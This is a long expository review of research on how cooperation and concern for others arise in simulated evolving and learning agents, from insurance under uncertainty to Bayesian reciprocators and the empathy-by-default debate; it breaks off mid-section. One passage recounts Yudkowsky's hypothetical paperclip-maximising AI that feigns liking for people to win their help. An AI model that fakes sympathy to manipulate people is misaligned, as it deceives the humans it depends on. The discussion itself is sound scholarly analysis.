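Some biologists think that a harsh or unpredictable world encourages cooperation by itself. In *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007) point to alpine plants that compete less where conditions are severe, and to human groups that share hunted meat. They first argue that harshness makes food seem more uncertain. When foraging is hard, small items aren't worth an animal's effort and count as no food at all, so its food supply varies more. The proof requires that more than half of the food supply remains worth taking.

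Andras and colleagues then simulated agents that wandered around a flat world, each with an inherited probability of cooperating. At every step, an agent played a social dilemma with one of its ten nearest neighbours, and the result determined its average income. Its actual income varied randomly around that average, by an amount the researchers set. Agents that could not cover their living costs died, and richer agents left more offspring. The researchers ran 20 populations of about 1,500 agents at each of three levels of this uncertainty. The surviving populations settled at higher levels of cooperation when income was more uncertain.

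They had no mathematical explanation for this, but they compared cooperation to insurance. Suppose an agent needs 2 units of food a day and finds either 6 or none, with equal chance. Alone, it starves on half of all days. If it pairs up with another agent and the lucky one gives 3 units to the unlucky one, each starves only when both find nothing, which happens on a quarter of days. Their average income stays the same. If each agent found exactly 3 units every day, sharing would not help, because neither would ever starve.

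Insurance alone doesn't prevent free riding. In the example, an agent that accepts food but never gives any starves just as rarely as one that shares, and it keeps more food. Under uncertainty, a gift can save the recipient's life while taking little from the giver, so b rises relative to c. This makes every condition in Nowak's table easier to meet, but at least one must still be met for cooperation to spread.

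Several features of the simulation could have met this condition. Offspring started life clustered around their parent's last position, so agents often played against kin, and Andras and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed. They also measured cooperation only in the populations that survived, so differences between whole populations could affect the result. The share of meetings in which cheating brought no extra gain also rose with uncertainty, although they ruled out a change in the type of game as the explanation. The simulation is decent evidence that uncertain income can help cooperation in a world where families live close together, but it does not isolate uncertainty as the cause. It also tested uncertainty about food, while the argument about modelling concerns uncertainty about what other agents will do.

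Harsh conditions can also remove the dilemma. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* describes the "common enemy" hypothesis that organisms cooperate against a predator or a bad climate because each gains by doing so, an idea that goes back to Kropotkin. If two agents will both be eaten unless both push a boulder across the cave mouth, they do not need reciprocity or concern for each other to cooperate. They may stop helping each other once the predator has gone.

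The evidence from people is mixed, and it concerns how individuals respond to hardship, not what selection favours over generations. *Environmental adversity is associated with lower investment in collective actions* questions the insurance account. It suggests that hardship may increase cooperation in small communities where people seldom deal with outsiders, and reduce it in large ones, where cheats are more common. According to *Childhood environmental adversity is not linked to lower levels of cooperative behaviour*, questionnaires and field experiments fairly consistently associate adversity with less cooperation, but its own economic games did not show this link.

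Uncertainty can destroy cooperation when it affects agents' actions. If one of two tit-for-tat players refuses by mistake, the other refuses in the next round, the first then retaliates, and they keep taking turns. Each now averages 1 point a round instead of 2, until another mistake restores cooperation or leaves both refusing. Generous tit-for-tat avoids most of this by forgiving some refusals, with a probability of 1 − c/b according to Nowak, or two thirds in the running example. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it did well and otherwise changes it. Nowak considers this strategy better than tit-for-tat at maintaining cooperation but worse at starting it among refusers. An agent that could tell a mistake from a deliberate refusal might do better than either. This is one attraction of designs like the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers its partner's motives.

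A dangerous world also shortens relationships. If each partner has a 90 per cent chance of surviving until the next round, the probability that they meet again, w, is 0.81. If each has a 50 per cent chance, w falls to 0.25, below the one third that tit-for-tat needs. An experimenter who makes the world harsher may therefore make sharing food more advantageous while weakening reciprocity.

### Agents with inherited rewards

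The results so far mostly concern agents with simple inherited strategies. Reinforcement learners learn their own strategies, so evolution can act on what they find rewarding. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using two grid worlds and groups of five agents drawn from a population of 50. In Cleanup, agents collected apples from a field, but apples grew only if an agent left the field to clean a polluted aquifer, which earned no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back faster where other apples remained, and an area picked bare never recovered.

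Each agent learned from the apples it collected, minus any penalties, plus an extra "intrinsic" reward. A small neural network produced this extra reward from the recent or expected rewards of all five players. Learning changed the agents' behaviour during their games, and evolution changed the small network more slowly. The researchers varied who played together and how they scored the networks. These were the results when the networks used recent rewards:

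| Who played together | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents | None | No reward in Cleanup, about 400 for the group in Harvest |
| Random agents | One for each agent, scored on that agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | None | As poor as random agents without a network |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | One for each agent, scored on that agent's own return | Very high in both |
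| Random agents | One shared by all five, scored on the group's return | About as high |

Cooperation spread under two arrangements, both of which correspond to mechanisms biologists already knew about. In the first, agents inherited their motives and were sorted by cooperativeness, so cooperators received the benefits of cooperation. With random partners, selection mostly produced selfish motives, and sorting was not enough if the agents still learned only from their own apples. In the second, the agents in a group shared a reward network. A selfish network could therefore never exploit an unselfish one within a group, and networks competed only through the success of their groups.

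In Cleanup, the best shared networks evolved to make other agents' rewards rewarding, much like a positive λ. Wang and colleagues gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, so no agent had to work out how another was doing. Their experiment shows that selection can produce an unselfish motive without any modelling of minds. It could not test whether such a motive would survive against selfish rivals in the same group, because the agents in a group shared one network.

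Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built concern for others directly into the reward. Each agent has a string of genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they share. The agents learned to play the donation game, in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. In one experiment, 64 agents, one for every possible string of six two-valued genes, all played one another and learned a separate response to each opponent. Agents cooperated with opponents for whom h was above c/b, as Hamilton's rule suggests, and none cooperated without the genetic term. In another experiment, agents had to treat every neighbour alike. They cooperated more when b was larger relative to c and when they had fewer links to agents outside their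 own genetic community.

These results confirm that learners pursue the reward they receive. They provide little evidence about evolution, because the genes were fixed and no agent was born, died or left copies. The measure of similarity also differs from relatedness in biology, which counts genes shared through common descent. Two random strings of two-valued genes share half their genes by chance, so unrelated agents in this world count, on average, as full siblings. With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent would want to help 41 of the other 63.

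The larger claims in the paper are plans and hypotheses. Rosseau and colleagues intend to put such agents into Neural MMO, a simulated world with food, water and combat, and let them reproduce and mutate. They expect growing scarcity to make agents favour closer relatives, followed by an arms race of increasingly complex strategies. They also imagine an agent type related to two hostile types learning to mediate between them, or joining one to wipe out the other. The network games don't support any of this. Their population never changed, and each action was a single choice to cooperate or refuse.

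### How the experimenter can build in the answer

Designers can easily overlook the choice of where newborn agents appear. Placing them beside their parents is simple to program and looks natural, but it also raises relatedness (r) between neighbours. A useful control is to scatter newborns at random while keeping everything else the same, including how long neighbours stay together afterwards. If cooperation then collapses, kinship was probably sustaining it.

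The level of selection can determine the result even more directly. When an experimenter scores whole groups, as in hide-and-seek, agents have little reason not to cooperate with the rest of their group. The experimenter can test how much group scoring contributes to cooperation by basing each agent's score partly on the group's result and partly on its own, then gradually reducing the group's share.

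The experimenter should also vary how likely agents are to meet again. If they nearly always do, even a strategy as simple as tit-for-tat will persist, so cooperation is not evidence of more sophisticated minds. Because reciprocity has trouble getting started, the experimenter should also begin some runs with agents that cooperate and others with agents that refuse to.

The experimenter also has to decide which agents compete for places in the next generation. Suppose there are two islands with ten agents each, and every agent gets 2 points from foraging. On one island all the agents cooperate and earn 2 more points each, while on the other they all refuse. If the agents compete for 20 places across both islands, in proportion to their points, the cooperators can expect two thirds of the places. If each island fills its own ten places, the cooperators get only half, so their extra food gains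 them no extra places. If a single refuser then arrives on their island, it will earn 5 points to their 4 or less, and its descendants will take over. The experimenter can produce either outcome by changing one line of code that looks like a detail of how agents reproduce.

To learn whether modelling others helps agents cooperate, the experimenter should choose a world in which simpler agents fail to cooperate. When w is 0.25, two tit-for-tat players earn about 2.67 points each per match, less than the 3 that a refuser earns against one of them. If the experimenter scatters newborns and scores agents individually, simple reciprocators should lose. Agents that model others might still cooperate, for example by watching how a stranger treats another agent and predicting whether the stranger will cooperate with them.

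## Measuring whether agents that model others cooperate more

Making modellers compete with simpler agents is the most direct test of whether modelling helps agents cooperate. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test and provides the strongest evidence so far that modelling can help. Its agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, gives weight to a partner's payoff only to the extent that it infers the partner follows the same rule.

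### How the reciprocator decides

The reciprocator chooses whichever action gives it the highest utility, which it calculates as follows:

utility = own payoff + the sum of (each other agent's payoff × the belief that this agent is also a reciprocator)

The belief is a number between 0 and 1 and works like the other-regarding weight λ, except that it changes with the evidence. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for helping is again one third. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of its partner will sacrifice up to 2.7 points to give the partner 3, while one that is only 40 per cent sure will sacrifice no more than 1.2.

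The reciprocator's main rivals are selfish agents, for which λ is always 0, and altruists, for which λ is always 1. No agent can see another's type, so the reciprocator must infer it from behaviour. It begins with a 50 per cent belief that its partner is a reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to update these beliefs, multiplying its belief in each type by the probability that an agent of that type would have acted that way, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

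For example, suppose Alice and Bob take turns to decide whether to pay 1 point to give the other 3, and each does the opposite of what it intends 2.5 per cent of the time. Bob is a reciprocator. Alice goes first and refuses. A selfish agent would refuse with probability 0.975, but a reciprocator or an altruist would refuse only by mistake, with probability 0.025. Bob therefore calculates:

- Reciprocator: 0.50 × 0.025 = 0.0125
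- Altruist: 0.25 × 0.025 = 0.00625
- Selfish: 0.25 × 0.975 = 0.24375

The total is 0.2625, so Bob's belief that Alice is a reciprocator falls to 0.0125 ÷ 0.2625, or about 5 per cent. Bob would lose 1 point by giving her 3, and doing so is now worth only 0.14 points to him, so he refuses.

If Bob had refused first, Alice's refusal would be much weaker evidence that she is selfish, because a reciprocator would also refuse a partner that seemed selfish. To account for this, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Modelling every layer separately would take far too much computation, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a shortcut. Bob works out what an outside observer would believe after seeing everything he and Alice have both seen, and assumes that Alice believes the same.

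The table shows Bob's beliefs about Alice after different events, calculated in this way.

| What has happened | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish | Bob's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% | Pays |
| Alice pays | 66% | 33% | 1% | Pays |
| Alice refuses | 5% | 2% | 93% | Refuses |
| Bob refuses, then Alice refuses | 66% | 1% | 33% | Pays |
| Bob refuses, then Alice pays | 5% | 93% | 2% | Refuses |

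This lets two reciprocators recover from a mistake. If Bob refuses by accident and Alice refuses in return, he still thinks she is probably a reciprocator, so he helps on his next turn. His help brings her belief that he is one back up to 50 per cent, and she helps too. Two tit-for-tat players would need another mistake to recover. Bob's behaviour is less attractive in the last row, where he refuses to help a generous partner because he values only his own type.

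### A world in which no two games are alike

An agent using a strategy like tit-for-tat needs to know which move counts as cooperation. People often have to cooperate in situations they have never met, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a Game Generator, which creates a new decision each time. It makes one agent the donor, with one or two other agents as possible recipients, and gives the donor a random number of options. Each option takes a random amount from the donor and gives a recipient that amount plus a random extra amount. The donor can also do nothing. The options have no labels, so agents must judge them by their payoffs alone.

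In the main experiments, the random cost averaged 1 point and the random benefit averaged 5, so a recipient gained 6 points on average from an option that took 1 from the donor, twice the return in the running example. The distribution of costs implies that more than a third of the options took nothing from the donor. The world was therefore favourable to cooperation, though selfish agents could still do well in it.

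The population had ten agents. In each generation, one agent copied the type of another, favouring high scorers, or very occasionally switched to a random type. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues calculated each type's long-run share of the population. With an action error rate of 2.5 per cent, selfish agents were the most common type when pairs played fewer than three rounds, and reciprocators were when pairs played three or more. A reciprocator usually helps a selfish partner before learning that the partner is selfish, and in a short game it has little time to make up the loss. In games of nine rounds, reciprocators did better than selfish agents until the error rate reached about 30 per cent.

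The same agent could also cooperate with strangers. In another set of simulations, no pair met more than once, so direct reciprocity was impossible, but agents could sometimes watch others interact. Reciprocators beat selfish agents only when enough interactions were public. Cooperation survived action error rates above 20 per cent, but selfish agents won once the perception error rate reached 7.5 per cent, even when every agent observed every interaction.

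The shortcut helps to explain this weakness. The reciprocator can allow for a partner that missed an event, but not for one that saw it differently. Suppose Carol wrongly thinks she saw Bob refuse to help Alice. She then refuses to help Bob and expects everyone to understand why, but the others see her turn down a good partner and conclude that she is probably selfish.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also compared the reciprocator with well-known strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a family of games that includes the donation game. The populations had 100 agents, and the rivals included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, extortion strategies, and win-stay, lose-shift. Without the reciprocator, cooperation collapsed when the error rate went above 10 per cent. With it, cooperation survived at two to three times that rate, and also in shorter games and at lower ratios of benefit to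 cost. The reciprocator did well whether players moved at the same time or took turns, while the most successful older strategy differed between the two versions.

### What the contest leaves out

Comparing populations with and without the reciprocator comes close to testing whether modelling causes cooperation. But taking out the reciprocator removes both its ability to infer other agents' types and its regard for their payoffs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote that regard into the utility rule, so selection could only act on the two together. The altruists, which had regard without modelling, did poorly. The experiment included no agent that modelled others well but cared only about its own points, so it cannot show that modelling leads agents to care about others.

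The selfish agents in these simulations considered only the immediate payoff of each decision, so they never helped a partner in order to win its trust. A selfish agent that planned ahead might be a more dangerous rival, because it could help in every round except the last. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no agent can fake the reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. Their argument is convincing for impatient cheats, whose selfishness soon shows, but a patient cheat would look like a reciprocator until it had nothing left to gain from helping.

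The reciprocator also gives up no resources to do all this reasoning. When groups of agents see different interactions, each reciprocator may have to keep separate beliefs for every group of observers, and ten agents can form up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such groups. As in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, it is therefore unclear whether modelling others would still be worthwhile if it used resources.

### Modelling without built-in regard

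*Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) came closer to isolating the effect of modelling others. Its agents differed only in how deeply they reasoned about opponents, from level 0 to level 4. A level-0 agent learned how often its opponent made each choice. A level-1 agent assumed its opponent was at level 0 and tried to work out what that opponent expected. A level-2 agent had to work out whether its opponent was at level 0 or level 1, and so on. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents at every level refused to cooperate, and Devaine and colleagues concluded that theory of mind alone could not explain human altruism.

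These agents chose the best reply to the partner's next move, which in a social dilemma is always to refuse to cooperate. Comparing them with the successful reciprocator suggests that modellers cooperate in a single decision because of their regard for others, and that modelling helps them direct that regard towards partners that will return it. The comparison does not rule out that modellers who care about their future scores could learn to cooperate out of self-interest.

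McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved strategies instead of choosing them in advance. Each agent was a small neural network that received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Mutations could add or remove nodes, up to ten for computation and ten for memory. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of nodes and deducted a small fitness penalty for each one. They ran populations of 50 networks for 50,000 generations, ten times in each of two games. One was equivalent to a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, with 2 points added to each player's payoff. The other was the snowdrift game, in which two stranded drivers would each rather let the other clear the road, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

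In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level. Networks with more nodes could cooperate selectively, for example by forgiving one refusal but not two, or by no longer cooperating with a partner that never cooperated. But populations with larger networks cooperated less on average in the prisoner's dilemma (a correlation of −0.23) and only very slightly more in the snowdrift game (0.009). Their level of cooperation also varied more widely. Selective cooperators made cooperation common, which let simple, unconditional cooperators spread. Refusers and networks that cooperated at first and later stopped could then easily exploit these unconditional cooperators.

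This is good evidence that the demands of cooperation can select for intelligence. It only weakly supports the claim that intelligence makes a population cooperative, and it doesn't show that the networks had a theory of mind. The number of nodes indicates how complex a network's behaviour could be, but a network can store a run of bad payoffs without representing its partner's goals.

In one model, reasoning about others helped cooperation only when the reasoning was mistaken. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns to take most of a pot or leave it to grow. The pot starts at 0.50 and doubles each time a player waits. The player who takes it gets 80 per cent, and the other gets the rest. If the first player takes the pot immediately, it gets 0.40 and its partner gets 0.10. If it waits and its partner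 then takes the pot, it gets 0.20 and its partner gets 0.80. Waiting is therefore a form of cooperation. Fully rational players take the pot at the first opportunity, because each expects the other to take it on the next turn.

Each agent inherited a belief about how long others would wait and a number of reasoning steps, from zero to four. An agent with zero steps took the pot when it believed others would. Each additional step tended to make an agent move earlier, to take the pot before its partner did, so for a given belief more reasoning usually meant less cooperation. But when agents sometimes made reasoning errors, the population evolved to consist mostly of agents that reasoned a few steps ahead and expected others to wait longer than they did. Many waited until about halfway through the game. Without theory of mind, strong selection produced agents that took the pot immediately.

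This result depends on several modelling choices. Lenaerts and colleagues set the error rate at 19 per cent and chose the strength of selection to match how people play the game in laboratories, so the result resembles human behaviour partly because the model was fitted to it. When the error rate was below about 12 per cent, selection favoured taking the pot at once. Two other versions of the reasoning process favoured agents that used one step of reasoning or none. Agents with little or no reasoning also did best when the pot stayed the same size, so waiting created nothing extra to share.

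The best evidence that self-interested modellers can learn to cooperate comes from a study that Agüera y Arcas co-authored with his group at Google. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that read the whole history of a game and could adapt to a partner as they played. Each learner tried to maximise only its own reward in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. It played half its games with another learner and half with simple agents that responded to the previous round with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities, and it was not told in advance which kind of partner it had. Under these conditions, the learners came to cooperate with one another.

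The learners stopped cooperating when Weis and colleagues removed the simple agents and the initial training on games between them. They also stopped when they were given information about their partner's identity at the start of each game. The second finding fits poorly with the claim that agents cooperate because they understand one another, since these learners knew more about their partners and cooperated less. They cooperated only when they had to work out during the game what kind of partner they had.

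Weis and colleagues explained why in three further experiments. They first trained a learner against many simple agents, and it learned to recognise how a partner behaved and adjust within a single game. They then froze this learner and trained a new one against it. The new learner learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting the way it adapted to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. Finally, they made two extortioners play each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training reinforced this until both cooperated.

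So modelling can lead to cooperation through mutual pressure, without any regard for others. This supports the first half of the argument's fourth step, that modellers come to cooperate, but not the second half, that they come to care. The agents learned in a single game and didn't reproduce, so the experiment doesn't show that selection would preserve them in a population of rivals that need fewer resources. They may also have inferred only how a partner tends to respond, which requires less than a theory of its goals and beliefs.

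### Modelling in pure competition

Finding agents that model others is not itself a sign of cooperation, because modelling also helps agents defeat one another. Devaine and colleagues had their agents play hide-and-seek with two hiding places, where one player's gain was always the other's loss. Level-0 agents died out first, then level-1 agents, and so on until only those at the highest level were left.

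Devaine and colleagues compared this with the "battle of the sexes", in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. The population settled into a mixture of level-1 and level-2 agents, because reasoning beyond level 2 gave no advantage. Competition therefore favoured more elaborate modelling than coordination did. Two agents that both reasoned at level 0, or both at level 1, coordinated badly, and pairs did better when one partner reasoned at a higher level than the other. Ordinary reinforcement learners, when added to the population, survived only if games were very short. Coordination is also easier to achieve than cooperation in a social dilemma, because neither partner can gain by letting the other down.

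De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, likewise simulated four competitive games and found that agents could win by reasoning about what their opponent thought they believed. Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) also used competition in experiments with chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for two pieces of food, and the low-ranking one tended to go for the piece that only it could see. This suggests that chimpanzees know something about what their rivals can see, although they may simply have learned to avoid food in front of a dominant animal's eyes.

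Modelling others can damage a relationship that might have gone well. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulated pairs of agents whose interests partly conflict. Agents that judged their partner's sophistication correctly could protect themselves from deception. But agents that reasoned three levels deep could become suspicious even of a partner acting at random, because they mistook its behaviour for a deliberate plan. An experimenter who finds deep reasoning and little cooperation should therefore check whether the agents have good reason to distrust one another.

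### How to test for modelling itself

Modelling others is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation, so the experimenter has to measure it separately. A good first test is to pair the agent with partners it has never met. Weis and colleagues did something similar in their first experiment, where a trained learner adapted to particular fixed strategies within one game. However, those strategies belonged to the same family as the training partners, all of which responded only to the previous round. A harder test would use partners that follow a different kind of rule, such as refusing to cooperate for ten rounds after a defection.

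A false-belief task tests whether an agent can distinguish what its partner believes from what is true. In the version for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. Most children correctly say the basket from about age four.

In a simulated world, an agent could watch a rival store food in the left den, then watch a third agent move the food to the right den. The observer earns a reward for reaching the den where the rival will go next. In half the trials the rival sees the move and goes right, and in the other half it doesn't see it and goes left. An observer that always goes to the food will be right half the time, and so will one that always goes where the rival stored it. An observer that tracks the rival's belief can be right every time. One that guesses would get 15 or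 more of 20 trials right only about 2% of the time.

The agent might still pass by learning that a rival goes left whenever it has been away. To rule this out, the experimenter can keep the rival nearby in some trials but put a wall between it and the food. The experimenter should also avoid training the agent on this task, because with enough practice it could learn the correct answers without learning anything about beliefs.

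Another approach is to fit two models to the agents' choices, one that includes inference about the partner and one that doesn't, and see which predicts the choices better. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston demonstrated this in *Game Theory of Mind* (2008) with simulated and real data from the stag hunt, in which hunters do best by catching a stag together but can catch smaller prey alone. The method can show whether players reason about each other and how deeply. However, the result depends on which models are compared, and a simple habit the researcher didn't consider might fit the choices just as well.

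In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) varied only what people believed about their opponents. The participants all played against artificial agents that modelled them, but some thought they were playing another person and others thought they were gambling. They beat the more sophisticated agents when they thought the game was social and lost to them when they thought it was gambling. Whether people use their ability to model others evidently depends on what they believe about the game, so an agent that fails one test of this ability may still have it.

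To test whether modelling sustains cooperation, the experimenter has to disrupt the modelling. One way is to replace the record of a partner's past behaviour with that of a different agent of a randomly chosen type. The agent then receives just as much information, but none of it helps to predict this partner. This is better than hiding the record, which would also give the agent less to process and could change its behaviour for that reason. The experimenter should confirm that the agent's predictions have become worse, and give the same false records to tit-for-tat players for comparison. Tit-for-tat players will also cooperate less, because they too rely on the record. A larger fall among the modellers, down to the level of the simpler agents they had previously outperformed, would be evidence that modelling matters.

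## Checking whether prediction has turned into concern

An agent that models and helps its partner may value the partner's welfare or expect something in return. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as helping benefits the agent. The argument that prediction can create concern by itself starts from Kulveit's point that the easiest way to predict another person is to use one's own mind as the model.

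### Using one's own mind as the model

In 1986 the philosopher Robert Gordon suggested that we explain other people's actions by putting ourselves in their place, an idea philosophers call simulation theory. Suppose you want to guess what a friend will do when she misses the last train home. You could work it out from general facts about human behaviour, but it is easier to imagine missing the train yourself, see what you would decide, and assume she will decide the same.

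You can imagine your friend's panic without running out to look for a taxi, so the brain must keep the simulation partly separate from its own plans. The argument for empathy assumes that this separation is incomplete, and that imagining the panic makes you a little anxious too. In their influential paper *Empathy* (2002), Preston and de Waal proposed that when an animal perceives another's state, its brain activates its own representations of that state, which set off responses in its body. They think this mechanism helps alarm spread through a group and helps mothers respond to their infants. They also think it helps animals model competitors and predators, so an animal can use it without wanting to help the one it is modeling.

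Simulating a feeling doesn't always mean sharing it. In the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default*, one reader described coming from behind to win a strategy game, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling at it.

### The dispute over mirror neurons

Some neurons in a macaque's brain, called mirror neurons, fire both when the monkey grasps an object and when it watches someone else grasp one. In 1998 the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman linked these neurons to simulation theory. If brains automatically copy other people's states, that copying might seem enough to explain empathy.

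The psychologist Gregory Hickok thinks mirror neurons can't even explain how we understand actions. In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009), he concluded that no experiment on monkeys had tested the theory directly and that the human evidence counted strongly against it. He told the World Science Festival (2014) that people with cerebral palsy may have severe difficulty speaking and still understand words as well as anybody. If people understood speech by simulating the movements that produce it, those who could not make the movements should have trouble understanding it. He said that the Italian group behind the theory considered a decisive test impossible, because the mirror system covers so much of the brain that destroying it would damage other abilities too.

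Heyes and Catmur, in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed a further ten years of research. They concluded that the brain areas containing mirror neurons help distinguish simple features of an action, such as the type of grip, but don't help infer the intention behind it. Heyes believes mirror neurons form after birth, when a baby repeatedly does something and sees it done at the same time, as when a parent imitates the baby. According to BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, she thinks it is easy to create them and to stop them from mirroring. *Learning to understand others' actions*, however, argues that neurons could acquire their mirror properties through learning and still contribute to understanding.

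Whoever is right, the dispute is about cognitive empathy. A brain could use mirror neurons to work out other people's intentions and still be indifferent to what happens to those people. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that a general model of the world should contain mirror neurons, because representing an action the same way whoever performs it saves effort. He expects artificial agents trained among other agents to develop them too. Finding mirror units in a simulated agent would therefore not be evidence of concern.

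### The step from predicting to caring

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats prediction and caring as two steps. He uses "empathy" to mean predicting another mind by making your own brain behave like it, and "sympathy" to mean smiling when the other person smiles and hurting when they hurt. Sympathy goes beyond prediction because it rewards and punishes the person who feels it, which gives them a reason to make others smile.

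Yudkowsky suspects that sympathy began with relatives. A mother could have had separate urges to feed, warm and protect her child, but wincing whenever the child winces covers all of these needs and many other dangers. In theory, evolution could have given her an abstract desire for her relatives to get what they want, but her brain would then have needed a definition of "wanting", whereas the machinery for mirroring others already existed. He suspects that sympathy next extended to allies, because somebody who winces when friends wince will avoid offending them in many situations. People can also turn sympathy off towards enemies. Yudkowsky thinks it is on by default, but admits that he bases this view on limited knowledge of anthropology.

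On Yudkowsky's account, prediction made concern possible, and evolution favoured it because of kinship and reciprocity. An experimenter can test this by evolving modellers without relatives nearby or lasting partners. If he is right, they should become good at prediction but remain indifferent to one another.

An artificial agent might never take the second step, because it does not have to predict others with its own mind. It can run a separate process for each of them, perhaps with different algorithms, and keep the results apart from its own motives. As Yudkowsky puts it, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips but still needs human help to get them. It would learn which actions make people like it and might display a smile for that reason.

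The paperclip AI example shows that an agent can predict others without sympathy, but not every artificial agent necessarily will. The paperclip AI chooses actions by calculating their results, whereas many simulated agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky associates with happiness. Using a separate process to predict others also takes memory, so an agent with a small network might instead reuse the circuits that handle its own experience. The experimenter should try both small and large networks before deciding whether agents take this shortcut.

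### Whether the feeling survives learning

Millidge believes that concern can begin as a mistake in learning, without kinship or reciprocity. The brain receives only a few basic rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but it has to judge an endless variety of situations. So it learns a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a situation will be from its similarity to earlier ones. The brain represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" similarly, because storing every concept separately for oneself and for others would take at least twice the space and experience. A reward model that has learned to rate one's own pain as bad may therefore rate hers as bad too.

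For example, suppose an agent's reward model rates a meal by adding two numbers, one because somebody is eating and one because the agent is the one eating. The agent has only seen its own meals, each worth 1 point, and its model has split the credit equally between the two numbers. The first time the agent watches another agent eat, it will expect 0.5 points.

But the agent never receives the points it predicts when another agent eats, as Byrnes objected in a comment on the post. Suppose the agent now alternates between watching others eat and eating, and after every meal it adjusts the numbers it used by a fifth of the error. It learns that only its own meals earn points, so the points it expects from another agent's meal fall to 0.17 after ten meals of each kind and to 0.005 after fifty.

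In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes illustrates this objection with tofu and feta, which look alike and are eaten the same way. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but only until the first bite, and no adult likes feta because it resembles tofu. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one, until learning corrects its reward model. Byrnes accepts that thinking about a friend eating tofu will always use some of the same neurons as thinking about eating it oneself, but he denies that this overlap can sustain a motive.

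In his replies, Millidge agreed that people often lose empathy with experience. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may have a mechanism that detects the shared feeling and adds a reward or a punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He also agreed that the original effect would probably disappear under strong optimisation, but he hoped designers could start from it and strengthen it. So both men think lasting concern needs something beyond the overlap, although Millidge thinks the overlap does more to start it.

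Most adults still flinch when they see someone punched hard in the stomach, although they have had years to learn that the punch doesn't hurt them. This is the usual counterexample to the claim that learning removes mistaken reactions. Byrnes replies that tensing your stomach takes almost no effort and failing to tense it can be very bad, so it is worth flinching 50 times for nothing to be ready for one real punch. Learning is therefore unlikely to remove the flinch. A sacrifice leaves an agent much worse off, so learning should soon remove it unless something maintains it. Showing that agents react to each other's injuries is therefore not enough to show concern.

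One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that a very social world might be enough to maintain concern for others, because their well-being would often predict your own. In the meal example, if other agents shared their food so that each of their meals brought the watcher 0.3 points on average, the watcher's expectation would settle at 0.3 instead of zero, but it would fall to zero once the sharing stopped. Byrnes therefore counts this as self-interest, and warns that people who are kind only because it benefits them will betray you when it no longer does. He doubts that habit would keep them kind, and gives the example that he was not allowed to drive as a child but started without a second thought when he was old enough. He thinks lasting kindness comes from innate drives, such as those that make parents love their children.

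These accounts differ on what happens as agents keep learning. Byrnes expects any concern that comes from overlap to fall quickly towards zero, and better prediction should not stop this. Millidge predicts more empathy towards agents that resemble the observer, and suggests that larger models may empathise more widely, though they may instead learn to make finer distinctions. If Kulveit is right, feelings should persist for as long as an agent predicts others by simulating them on its own machinery. To compare these predictions, an experimenter can save copies of an agent throughout its training and measure the other-regarding weight, λ, in each. If λ stays above zero where others' welfare brings the agent no benefit, some further mechanism is probably maintaining it.

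### What happens when the experimenter sets the concern

The effects of concern are easier to determine than its origins, because an experimenter can choose λ. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, with pairs of agents that played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both refused. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 5. Each agent predicted its partner's next move from the history of the game, and in some versions it also learned about the partner's character, including how much the partner cared.

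Their λ is a share. The agent multiplies its own payoff by 1 − λ and its partner's by λ, so 0.5 means equal regard and 1 means that it cares only about its partner. In a single round, the agent's choice depends on what it expects the partner to do:

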